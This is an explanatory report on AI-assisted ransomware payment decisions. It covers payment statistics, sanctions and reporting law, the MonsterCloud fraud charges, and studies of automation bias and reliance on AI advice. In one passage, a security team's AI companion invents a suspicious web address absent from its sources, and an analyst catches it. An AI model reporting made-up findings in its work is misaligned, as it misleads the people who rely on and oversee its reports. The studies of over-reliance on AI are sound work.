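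Chainalysis can see payments on the blockchain but relies on other sources for the number of attacks. Bashir (2026) describes these attacks as "claimed", and criminals' claims are an unreliable count of victims because gangs often remove a victim from their leak sites after it pays, and sometimes post old cases in bulk. Chainalysis' median payment is about a thirteenth of Sophos' median, probably because Chainalysis' data include many small victims, whereas Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees.

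The sources disagree on whether payment is becoming more common. The share of S-RM's cases that ended in payment rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, while GuidePoint's share fell from 50% in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21% a year later. At Coveware, the average payment fell by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the median rose by 167%, because a few very large payments had inflated the earlier average. A brief could therefore cite Coveware accurately for either "payments are falling" or "payments have more than doubled".

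People often repeat a statistic without saying which group it describes. Hurley's article reports that 86% of organisations refused to pay and that demands rose 47%. Both figures match Coalition's report on its own policyholders. A company with a different insurer, or none, might read "86% of organisations refuse" and conclude that refusing is normal for companies like itself. A slightly longer version, "In 2025, 86% of one insurer's policyholders hit by ransomware refused to pay", would let readers ask whether their company resembles those policyholders.

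Even a well-labelled payment rate shows only how many victims paid, not whether paying was wise. Figures on how many payers recovered their files or faced a second demand are more useful to someone deciding whether to pay, but they need the same labels.

### Sanctions

Neither the US nor the UK generally forbids private companies to pay a ransom, but both forbid payments to people under sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) manages the US sanctions list. Civil liability is strict, so a company can be liable even if it didn't know it was paying someone under sanctions. In its 2021 advisory on ransomware, OFAC also warns insurers, negotiators and others who help with a payment that they risk breaching sanctions. A victim can apply for a licence to pay, but there is a presumption that OFAC will refuse. If a payment breached sanctions, OFAC treats a prompt and complete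 report to law enforcement as a significant mitigating factor.

The British rules are similar. Since 2022, the UK Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, has been able to impose a civil penalty without proving that the payer knew or suspected the recipient was under sanctions. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Enforcement has been light so far. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

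Checking a name against a sanctions list takes minutes, but the gang's name on a ransom note doesn't show who will receive the money. Freelancers called affiliates do much of the work, carrying out attacks for a share of the ransom, and many of LockBit's moved to rival gangs after Operation Cronos. The US, Britain and Australia sanctioned LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, in May 2024. Someone who pays a gang founded last month can't easily rule out that some of the money will reach a sanctioned person. Criminals may also use another group's name, as researchers suspect somebody did with ShinyHunters in the attack on Cl0p.

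For this reason, a model shouldn't write that a payment is lawful. It can report who checked which name and bitcoin address, against which lists and when, and that they found no match. A lawyer then has to judge how much risk remains.

### Reporting duties and bans

The other rules, some of which are law and some only planned, cover who must report an attack or a payment and who may not pay at all.

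| Rule | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report a ransom payment within 72 hours | Australian businesses with a turnover above A$3 million, and operators of critical infrastructure | In force since May 2025 |
| Disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of judging it material | Companies listed in the US | In force since December 2023 |
| Report a ransom payment within 24 hours, and explain it within 30 days | Firms under New York's financial regulator | In force since December 2023 |
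| Pay no ransoms | State agencies and local governments in North Carolina and Florida | In force since 2022 |
| Report a ransom payment within 24 hours, and a major incident within 72 | US critical infrastructure | Passed in 2022, but binding only once a final rule takes effect |
| Pay no ransoms | British public bodies and critical infrastructure | Proposed on 3 December 2026 |
| Report a ransomware attack within 72 hours, and again after 28 days | Medium and large British organisations | Proposed on 3 December 2026 |

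Every US state also has a law on notifying people whose data has been stolen. In Britain, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Paying the criminals doesn't cancel these duties.

A law called CIRCIA requires the cybersecurity agency CISA to write the pending US rule. In 2025, CISA postponed the final version to May 2026. Dates like this get pushed back, so a brief should include the date a lawyer last checked each rule.

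Australia's rule requires businesses to report ransom payments, not attacks, so a victim that refuses to pay has nothing to report under it. The reporting period starts when the business pays or learns that someone else has paid on its behalf.

The British government intends to bar hospitals, councils, schools and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, from paying ransoms, but it still has to put the ban into its National Security Bill and get the bill through Parliament. Central government departments already refuse to pay as a matter of policy. Because the proposals are recent, a model drawing on headlines might wrongly write that the ban is already in force.

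Under an earlier version of the British plan, victims outside the banned sectors would have had to tell the government that they intended to pay, and it could have blocked payments that would breach sanctions. Martin reports that the December announcement doesn't mention this, and that victims would now disclose payments only afterwards. A British company would therefore get no official check on its sanctions screening before it paid.

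### Whether a ban would deter attackers

The case for a ban is that paying to rescue one hospital helps fund the attack on the next. Each victim has a reason to pay and hope that others refuse, and a law can stop them all from paying at once. The British government argues that criminals will lose interest in sectors that aren't allowed to pay. Its reporting rule serves a separate purpose, giving the police better information about attacks.

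Experts Martin cites doubt that banning ransom payments in only some sectors would change whom criminals attack, because ransomware gangs tend to break in wherever they find an opening. The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers, for security reasons. Martin asked a spokesperson how the ban could deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, but received no response.

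The secrecy is a weakness for the infrastructure part of the ban, but attackers can easily recognise a school or a hospital. Attackers also seem to research their victims after breaking in. In Sophos' survey, the median demand was about $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. A gang that adjusts its demands to its victims' revenue could also learn to drop victims that are banned from paying. It is unclear whether it would, since it could still sell the data or hope that the government will give way when patients are at risk.

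One objection to deterrence is that payment rates have been falling for years while attacks keep rising. Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence against deterrence because gangs post mainly the victims who refuse to pay. On Chainalysis' figures, the share of victims refusing rose from 37% in 2024 to 71% in 2025. On the crude assumption that gangs posted every victim who refused and nobody else, that rise would have nearly doubled the number of postings without any increase in attacks. AI is also making attacks cheaper, which could hide any effect of the refusals.

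A ban would harm organisations that have no other way to recover. In Sophos' survey, 72% of state and local governments with encrypted data paid, the highest rate of any sector, which Sophos attributes to pressure to restore public services quickly. A ban would leave that pressure in place and make tested backups much more important, but the government is offering £90 million of support to small and medium-sized businesses, not to the public bodies it wants to ban from paying.

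### Who can approve a payment

The law rarely specifies who decides whether to pay. Rudawski told Hurley that in companies, some combination of the chief executive, finance chief and operations chief usually decides, because they understand the cost of recovery and how the disruption affects the business. IT staff supply the recovery times and the "forensic picture" of what the attackers reached. A company's own rules may require the board to approve a payment of this size, which is much easier to find out before an attack.

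Public bodies can face stricter rules. Since September 2025, an Ohio county or city may pay a ransom only if its legislative body approves the payment in a formal resolution that explains why paying is in the community's best interest. If Union County paid Kairos over the May 2025 attack, it may have done so before that law took effect.

Cyber insurance policies commonly cover a ransom only if the insurer consented in writing beforehand, and many also require the victim to use negotiators and lawyers from an approved list. A company that pays without prior consent may have to bear the whole cost. The insurer's consent concerns only reimbursement. It neither authorises the company to pay nor makes an unlawful payment lawful.

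The insurer has its own money at stake, and may prefer a $300,000 ransom to a $2 million claim for lost business. Its advice may still be good, but a decision-maker can allow for an adviser's interest only if the adviser doesn't conceal it.

### The MonsterCloud charges

MonsterCloud, a Florida company, offered ransomware victims a way to recover their files without paying criminals. In October 2026 its owner, Zohar Pinhasi, appeared in a New York federal court on fraud charges. According to the US Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026), he told clients he had "proprietary tools" and "advanced decryption techniques". Prosecutors allege that he had no special technology and secretly paid the attackers for a key, which his staff used to try to unlock the files.

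The indictment alleges that Pinhasi paid criminals more than $8 million and charged clients more than $19 million. In August 2023, for example, he allegedly paid a ransom of about $8,200 and charged the client about $150,000. He faces two counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations are unproven.

Dudley (2026), in *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims*, points out that the indictment mirrors what the news organisation ProPublica published about MonsterCloud years earlier, in 2019. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware recovery firm boss charged with secretly paying attackers and overcharging victims*, reports that some testimonials on the company's website came from paid spokespeople. When one spokesperson asked Pinhasi in May 2019 whether the company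 really had its own decryption software, he allegedly replied that it did not.

If the allegations are true, the clients lost money and their adviser secretly reversed their decision not to pay a ransom. Some may have helped fund a gang they would have refused to pay on principle, and nobody on their side had the chance to check the recipient against a sanctions list.

People often worry that a model will steer a decision-maker in ways that are hard to see, and a human adviser can do the same with a stronger motive. A brief that relies on an outside firm's claim should therefore include how the firm earns its fee and whether anyone has verified the claim. A MonsterCloud client could have asked the company to explain, in technical terms, how it would recover the files without the attackers' key.

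## How people treat machine recommendations

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt from a machine, as when a board refuses to pay because the brief wrongly describes the backup as intact. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a brief might contain no false statements but leave out a second intrusion, so the board pays for a decryptor while the attackers still have access to the network.

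Errors of omission are a particular worry with a briefing-only model. A sceptical reader can ask for the evidence behind a sentence about the backup, but nothing in the briefing would lead them to ask about an intrusion it doesn't mention.

### Early experiments in flight simulators

Much of the early research concerned cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this kind with 80 students. Each student had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half the students had a computer aid, which gave no alert for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. These students knew the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

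Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't flag, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain their errors.

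The aid helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. A machine can therefore improve people's average performance and still make them much worse when it fails.

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely to make errors of commission and omission as people working alone, so adding a second reader may not help. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because a warning to distrust the machine gives people a reason to check its recommendations but little help in noticing what is missing from them.

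Accountability had a less clear effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found no significant difference when pilots were made accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A chief executive's honest account of what he or she checked during an attack may be unreliable for the same reason.

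In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

### How far advice moves a judgement

Researchers often measure advice-taking by how far a person moves towards the advice:

*Weight of advice* = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a chief executive expects a restore to take ten days. The estimate in the brief is four, and the executive settles on seven. The weight of advice is (7 − 10) ÷ (4 − 10), or 0.5, so the executive moved halfway toward the brief's estimate. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

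Whether 0.5 is a good score depends on how long the restore takes. If it takes four days, the executive gave the brief too little weight, and if it takes 12 days, the executive should have given it none. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, warns that agreement with a machine doesn't show whether people can tell its good advice from its bad advice. To test that, researchers have to give people both kinds and see whether they respond differently. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so the review offers limited guidance on how experts behave.

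The measure also has practical limits. It requires the person to make a first judgement before reading the advice, and that order can affect the result. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer first. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first judgement, because the formula then divides by zero. It can't detect an error of omission, because there is no advice to put into the formula.

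### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medicine has some of the best recent experiments, partly because researchers can score a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between 20 June and 15 August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

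The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, making a final choice and proposing sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the responses without knowing which group each doctor was in.

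Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score for the doctor's top diagnosis was also lower in the group that received flawed recommendations, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%. The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, only three of which had flawed recommendations. If those recommendations did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

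NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, though doctors were free not to use it. The trial is small, but the result is a concern for any organisation that plans to rely on a training course and a reminder that the model can make mistakes.

Long experience only partly protects people from following wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which established trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

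People may trust a machine's recommendation even when they can plainly see evidence against it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classifications of patients over their own evidence. In one of them, they did so even though the treatment had no effect.

### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same harm

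In a reply to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that its result shows the known effect of bad information, which misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes may also stop looking for the right one. The trial can't rule out this explanation, because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give some doctors the same recommendations, word for word, and attribute them to a human colleague. They could then calculate:

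*Extra harm from the machine* = (R₁ − W₁) − (R₂ − W₂)

The extra harm from an AI's wrong advice is the drop in doctors' average scores when its advice is wrong rather than right, minus the same drop when the advice comes from a colleague. The Pakistani trial estimates only the first drop, at 14 points, for a mixture of sound and flawed advice. If a colleague's errors also lower scores by 14 points, the extra harm is zero, and Zwaan and colleagues are right. If they lower scores by only four points, the other ten come from people's attitude to the machine.

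Wrong advice can apparently leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

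Whether advice came from the AI or the human analyst made little difference. Cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the analyst, while the public did so 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%).

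These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they don't measure the extra harm in the formula, and recognising a wing shape is very different from diagnosing a patient. They still tend to support Zwaan and colleagues' explanation. A board loses the same money whichever explanation is correct, but the remedy differs. The board should check a consultant's claim about the backup as carefully as the model's if the problem is bad information, but should check the model's claims more carefully if people are especially deferential to machines.

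### A warning light for doubtful advice

Since training alone didn't protect the doctors, the same team tried warning signals in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases.

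Every doctor in this trial received the flawed recommendations, but half of them also received two kinds of warning. One was a general statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The other gave a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers produced the rating by averaging assessments by three language models from different families.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. The doctors and the model were different from those in the earlier trial, and the second trial had no group with error-free advice, so we can't tell how much of the earlier 14-point loss the warnings would recover. The second trial also tested the two warnings together, so we can't tell which of them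 helped.

A traffic light based on agreement among three models might work less well for a ransom brief than for a diagnosis. The models can judge a diagnosis because they have all learned a great deal of medicine, but none of them has learned anything about a particular company's backup. If all three read the same out-of-date log, they will probably agree that a damaged backup is intact, and the light will be green. A board that trusts the light could be more confident in that false claim than if it had no warning system. The light also rates only what the brief contains, so it would not alert the board to anything the brief leaves out.

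### Experts who discount good advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

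The doctors with access to the model gained almost nothing from it, although it diagnosed more accurately than they did. Some may have dismissed good advice, which is under-reliance, but others may simply have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answer. The result is also two years old, and newer trials look better for doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved on conventional resources whether it gave the first or second opinion, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

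*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) shows in more detail how people discount advice. In its experiment, 377 US residents each viewed 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, they received an AI's assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

If an estimate above 50% counts as a guess of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so participants gained less than a third of the accuracy they would have gained by always following it.

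People who were unsure changed their estimates surprisingly little. Half of the participants knew that the AI correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. An "over 21" message is therefore about 2.8 times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under 21 (0.83 ÷ 0.30). If the evidence is independent, Bayes' rule says that a participant who starts out 45% confident that someone is over 21 should move to about 69%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved up by about eight points.

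People who were nearly certain moved much further than Bayes' rule suggests. Those who gave at most a 10% chance that the person was over 21 started at 2.5% on average, and an "over 21" message from the AI moved them to 31.8%. Bayes' rule would move them only to about 7%. That figure assumes their first estimates were reliable, and people who are often wrong when certain have good reason to move further. It also assumes the AI's mistakes were independent of theirs, which is generous to the AI because everyone was judging the same photograph.

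Participants updated their judgments in much the same way whether or not they were told how accurate the AI was. This hints that the case-by-case light in the trial of warning signals had more effect than the general accuracy figure, although nobody has tested the two separately. The participants were members of the public, not experts, but Kovach and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists also gave AI advice too little weight.

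The cadet experiment seems to show even more under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and followed incorrect advice in 9%. The figures for the cadets were 44.4% and 3.9%. But the comparison probably exaggerates under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues say they considered only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, and they count anyone who didn't switch as having rejected the advice. Yet their 1,592 trials for the public roughly match the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the 45.1% seems to include many trials in which people were right the first time and had no reason to switch.

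*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from before mid-2023, across many tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of person or AI alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23).

In one of those experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people using the AI were right 69% of the time. In a bird identification task from the same experiment, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

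Studies of newer, generative models still find that people working with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). These averages come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to combine 420 papers. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons could be used for the second average. Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts much about a particular company.

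The hotel reviews are the more worrying example for a chief executive. An executive who knows little about restoring servers may make a good estimate worse by adjusting it, and probably won't realize it.

### Reused text in a university's security team

Laboratory tasks don't show what professionals do with AI output in their own jobs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations center, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. The team built an AI companion that investigates an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It had read-only access to the university's systems, and a human analyst had to close every ticket.

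Six experienced analysts used the companion on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused some or all of its text in their closing reports for 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict in 67% of tickets and its recommended action in 69%. In the 34 tickets where they did not keep the recommended action, they deleted it and closed the ticket with no action, often leaving the rest of the draft almost unchanged.

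The analysts often had knowledge that the companion lacked. They closed as benign 26 of the 40 alerts it had labelled uncertain. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The SOC manager whose colleague recognised the nightly backups had described the same kind of knowledge.

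The 91% figure can't show whether the analysts checked the text, because an analyst who verifies a sound draft will paste it into the report, and so will one who hasn't read it. The deleted recommendations are better evidence of attention, because somebody at least read the end of the draft and disagreed with it. But an analyst can reject a recommendation without checking the facts above it.

A better measure is the share of wrong drafts that analysts catch, but the study has very few wrong drafts. In one ticket, the companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its searches. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. That is fair for that analyst on that ticket, but one catch out of one is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about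 3% and 100%.

Errors of omission are even harder to see in these records. Analysts never added an action that the companion hadn't recommended, which could mean that it never missed anything important or that the analysts missed the same things. To check, independent analysts could investigate the same alerts from scratch, which Banstola and colleagues suggest as a next step. An organisation could also plant known errors in a rehearsal.

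The analysts did care about evidence. In the first four weeks they used the companion on only three tickets, and they would not accept its written summaries of search results, even correct ones. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, which the search tool captured and the language model couldn't alter. In the final four weeks of the recording period, analysts used the companion on 47.9% of all tickets.

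This suggests that people rely more on a claim when they can see its source at a glance. The new feature may also simply have saved the analysts work, since they already had to attach screenshots to their reports. Either way, the analysts could see the evidence, and a later reviewer could check it. By the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### What carries over to a single ransom decision

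The harm from wrong facts is the finding most likely to apply to a chief executive. It appeared among trained doctors who knew their subject and could consult other sources, and it doesn't depend on people being especially deferential to machines. Most chief executives know less about forensic evidence than a doctor knows about diagnosis, so they are probably closer to the inexperienced radiologists. Judging by the two-person crews, having the whole board read the same brief may add little protection. An incident lead with separate information about the backup should help more than another reader of the same brief.

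The size of the effect can't be appldirectly to AI briefings, because half of the recommendations in the flawed sets were wrong and a good model should make far fewer errors in a brief. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As models improve, people may become more likely to miss each remaining error.

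Better models should usually still be safer, even if readers check their briefs less carefully. Suppose a model gets a decisive fact wrong in 10% of briefs and readers accept 40% of those errors, so a false fact influences 4% of decisions. If a better model errs in 1% of briefs and readers accept 80% of those errors, a false fact influences only 0.8% of decisions. These numbers are invented, but readers can't accept more than 100% of errors, so a tenfold drop in errors outweighs any loss of vigilance unless readers previously caught more than 90% of them.

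A bigger difference is that the analysts get more feedback than a chief executive does. The three busiest analysts each handled between 19 and 42 tickets with the companion in three months, and could learn which of its verdicts to distrust. A chief executive may face one ransom demand in a career, and won't find out afterwards what would have happened under the other choice. A company therefore has to learn how much weight to give its model before an attack, from rehearsals and from the staff who use the model every day.

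Stress could make the executive rely more or less on the AI's recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, notes that some studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. Having seven seconds to identify an aircraft creates some pressure, but no participant in these experiments risked losing a company.

People in emergencies can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. An executive who is sure that the company has no usable backup might similarly dismiss a correct report that it has one.

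The finding that an AI alone often beats a person with an AI applies only to part of the decision. Researchers can check whether a diagnosis or a bird identification is correct. A restore estimate can also be checked, so an executive who overrules the model's figure should have a specific reason. But whether to fund criminals to reopen a week earlier depends on what the organisation values, and no one can check the model's choice against a correct answer to show that it is better.

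Checking also takes more effort during an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The university analysts could confirm a claim by looking at a screenshot, but to confirm that a backup works, the chief executive may have to wake an engineer at four in the morning and wait three hours for a test restore as the attackers' deadline approaches.

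## Whether the model should recommend, and when to show its brief

A current model could read everything the food distributor has collected, write "refuse" at the top of the page and give good reasons for it. The argument for a briefing-only model, which leaves that word out, has three premises:

1. Whether to pay depends on values and duties that the model doesn't hold.
2. Naming an option anchors readers, meaning that it pulls their judgement towards that option whether or not it is the best one.
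3. A person is responsible for a decision only if they make it for reasons of their own.

The premises are each at least partly true, and together they support keeping any recommendation from the decision-maker until he or she has formed a view. They do not support the stronger conclusion that the model should withhold its recommendation altogether.

### Whose values decide

The distributor may have to lay off warehouse staff if it refuses to pay, but paying helps fund an attack on somebody else. Nobody can work out from log files how to weigh those harms, and the directors, not the model, will have to answer to a regulator if the money reaches a sanctioned gang.

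But outside lawyers don't share the directors' duties either, and boards routinely ask them for recommendations. The premise is a good reason not to let the model decide, but it does little to show that the model shouldn't advise. The board could also supply the values in advance, as it does with a payment ceiling. If it has agreed to accept two weeks of closure before paying, and engineers expect a restore to take nine days, the model can write that the board's own rule favours refusing.

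A bare recommendation such as "Pay, because a restore will take too long" combines a forecast of how long the restore will take, which an engineer can check, with a judgement about how long is too long, which is the board's to make. A reader who disagrees can't easily tell which of the two to dispute.

### How a named option shifts the reader

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared AI help with and without a recommendation. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others received a yes or no answer from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either with nothing else, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The rest could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation.

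The analysis used two measures from signal detection theory:

*Sensitivity*: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

*Threshold*: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false cases that they accept, and Z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells true cases from false ones. The threshold measures how much evidence they want before they accept a case.

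Suppose two directors read many claims that a backup is intact, half of them true. One accepts 69% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones, while the other accepts 84% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.5, and both are right 76.5% of the time. But the second director's threshold is −0.25, compared with +0.25 for the first, and the second accepts almost twice as many false claims.

Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but a bare recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with working alone, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who knew more about the task shifted just as much. When the recommendation was withheld, the threshold fell by 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant but is about half the effect of the bare recommendation. The reported tests compare each group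 only with people working alone, so they don't clearly show that withholding the recommendation solves the problem.

AI recommendations influence experts too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which physicians chose the treatment an AI had named in 26.8% of decisions when they saw its recommendation and in 8.0% when they didn't. This increase didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice.

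The anchoring premise is therefore well supported, but an anchor does harm only when the named option is worse than the one the reader would have chosen. A rough way to weigh this is:

*Net effect of recommending* = q × a − (1 − q) × b

Here q is the chance that the recommendation is right, a is the chance that a right one changes the reader's decision from bad to good, and b is the chance that a wrong one does the reverse. With invented values of 20% for a and 30% for b, recommending helps whenever q is above 60%. If q is 90%, recommending adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a good decision.

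A strong model may well pass that threshold on a question with a right answer, such as how long a restore will take. But q is hard even to define for the decision whether to pay, because there is no correct answer to check against. Anchoring is therefore a better reason to withhold a recommendation about paying than to withhold an estimate.

### Reasons of one's own

An executive who pays only because the model recommended it can give staff, shareholders or a judge little justification. But a person can accept advice and still have their own reasons, like a patient who questions a surgeon and then agrees to the operation. A brief with no recommendation doesn't guarantee this either, since a tired reader can pick the option with the longest paragraph. An organisation can test for this by asking the decision-maker to explain the choice, and what would have changed it, without mentioning which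 option the model favoured.

### Evidence for and against each option

Evaluative AI is a design meant to help people reason instead of giving them an answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, confident or not, and then justifies the advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

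Miller objects that conventional AI advice explains only why the machine's own answer is right, which gives an unconvinced reader little help in examining other options. Miller draws on research suggesting that experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few options, then look for evidence about each, and evaluative AI supports that search.

In a ransomware attack, the chief executive might type "I'm inclined to refuse." The model would reply that engineers restored a test server from the backup on Thursday, which supports refusing, and that the stolen files include customers' medical details, which may count against it. The executive could then test the options of paying or requesting more time in the same way. This exchange follows the executive's own thinking, rather than covering all the options at once as a written brief does, and is close to what Chiodo and colleagues call involved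 interaction.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when a person is accountable and has time to explore. A ransom payment meets these conditions, except that the person may not have enough time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the conventional approach "recommend and defend", and warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

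Miller's paper makes a case for the idea and doesn't test it. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, did so with 375 people in Germany. They read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age and whether they worked part-time, and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. The experiment scored them as follows:

*Brier score* = average of (p − o)²

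Here p is the estimated probability, and o is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

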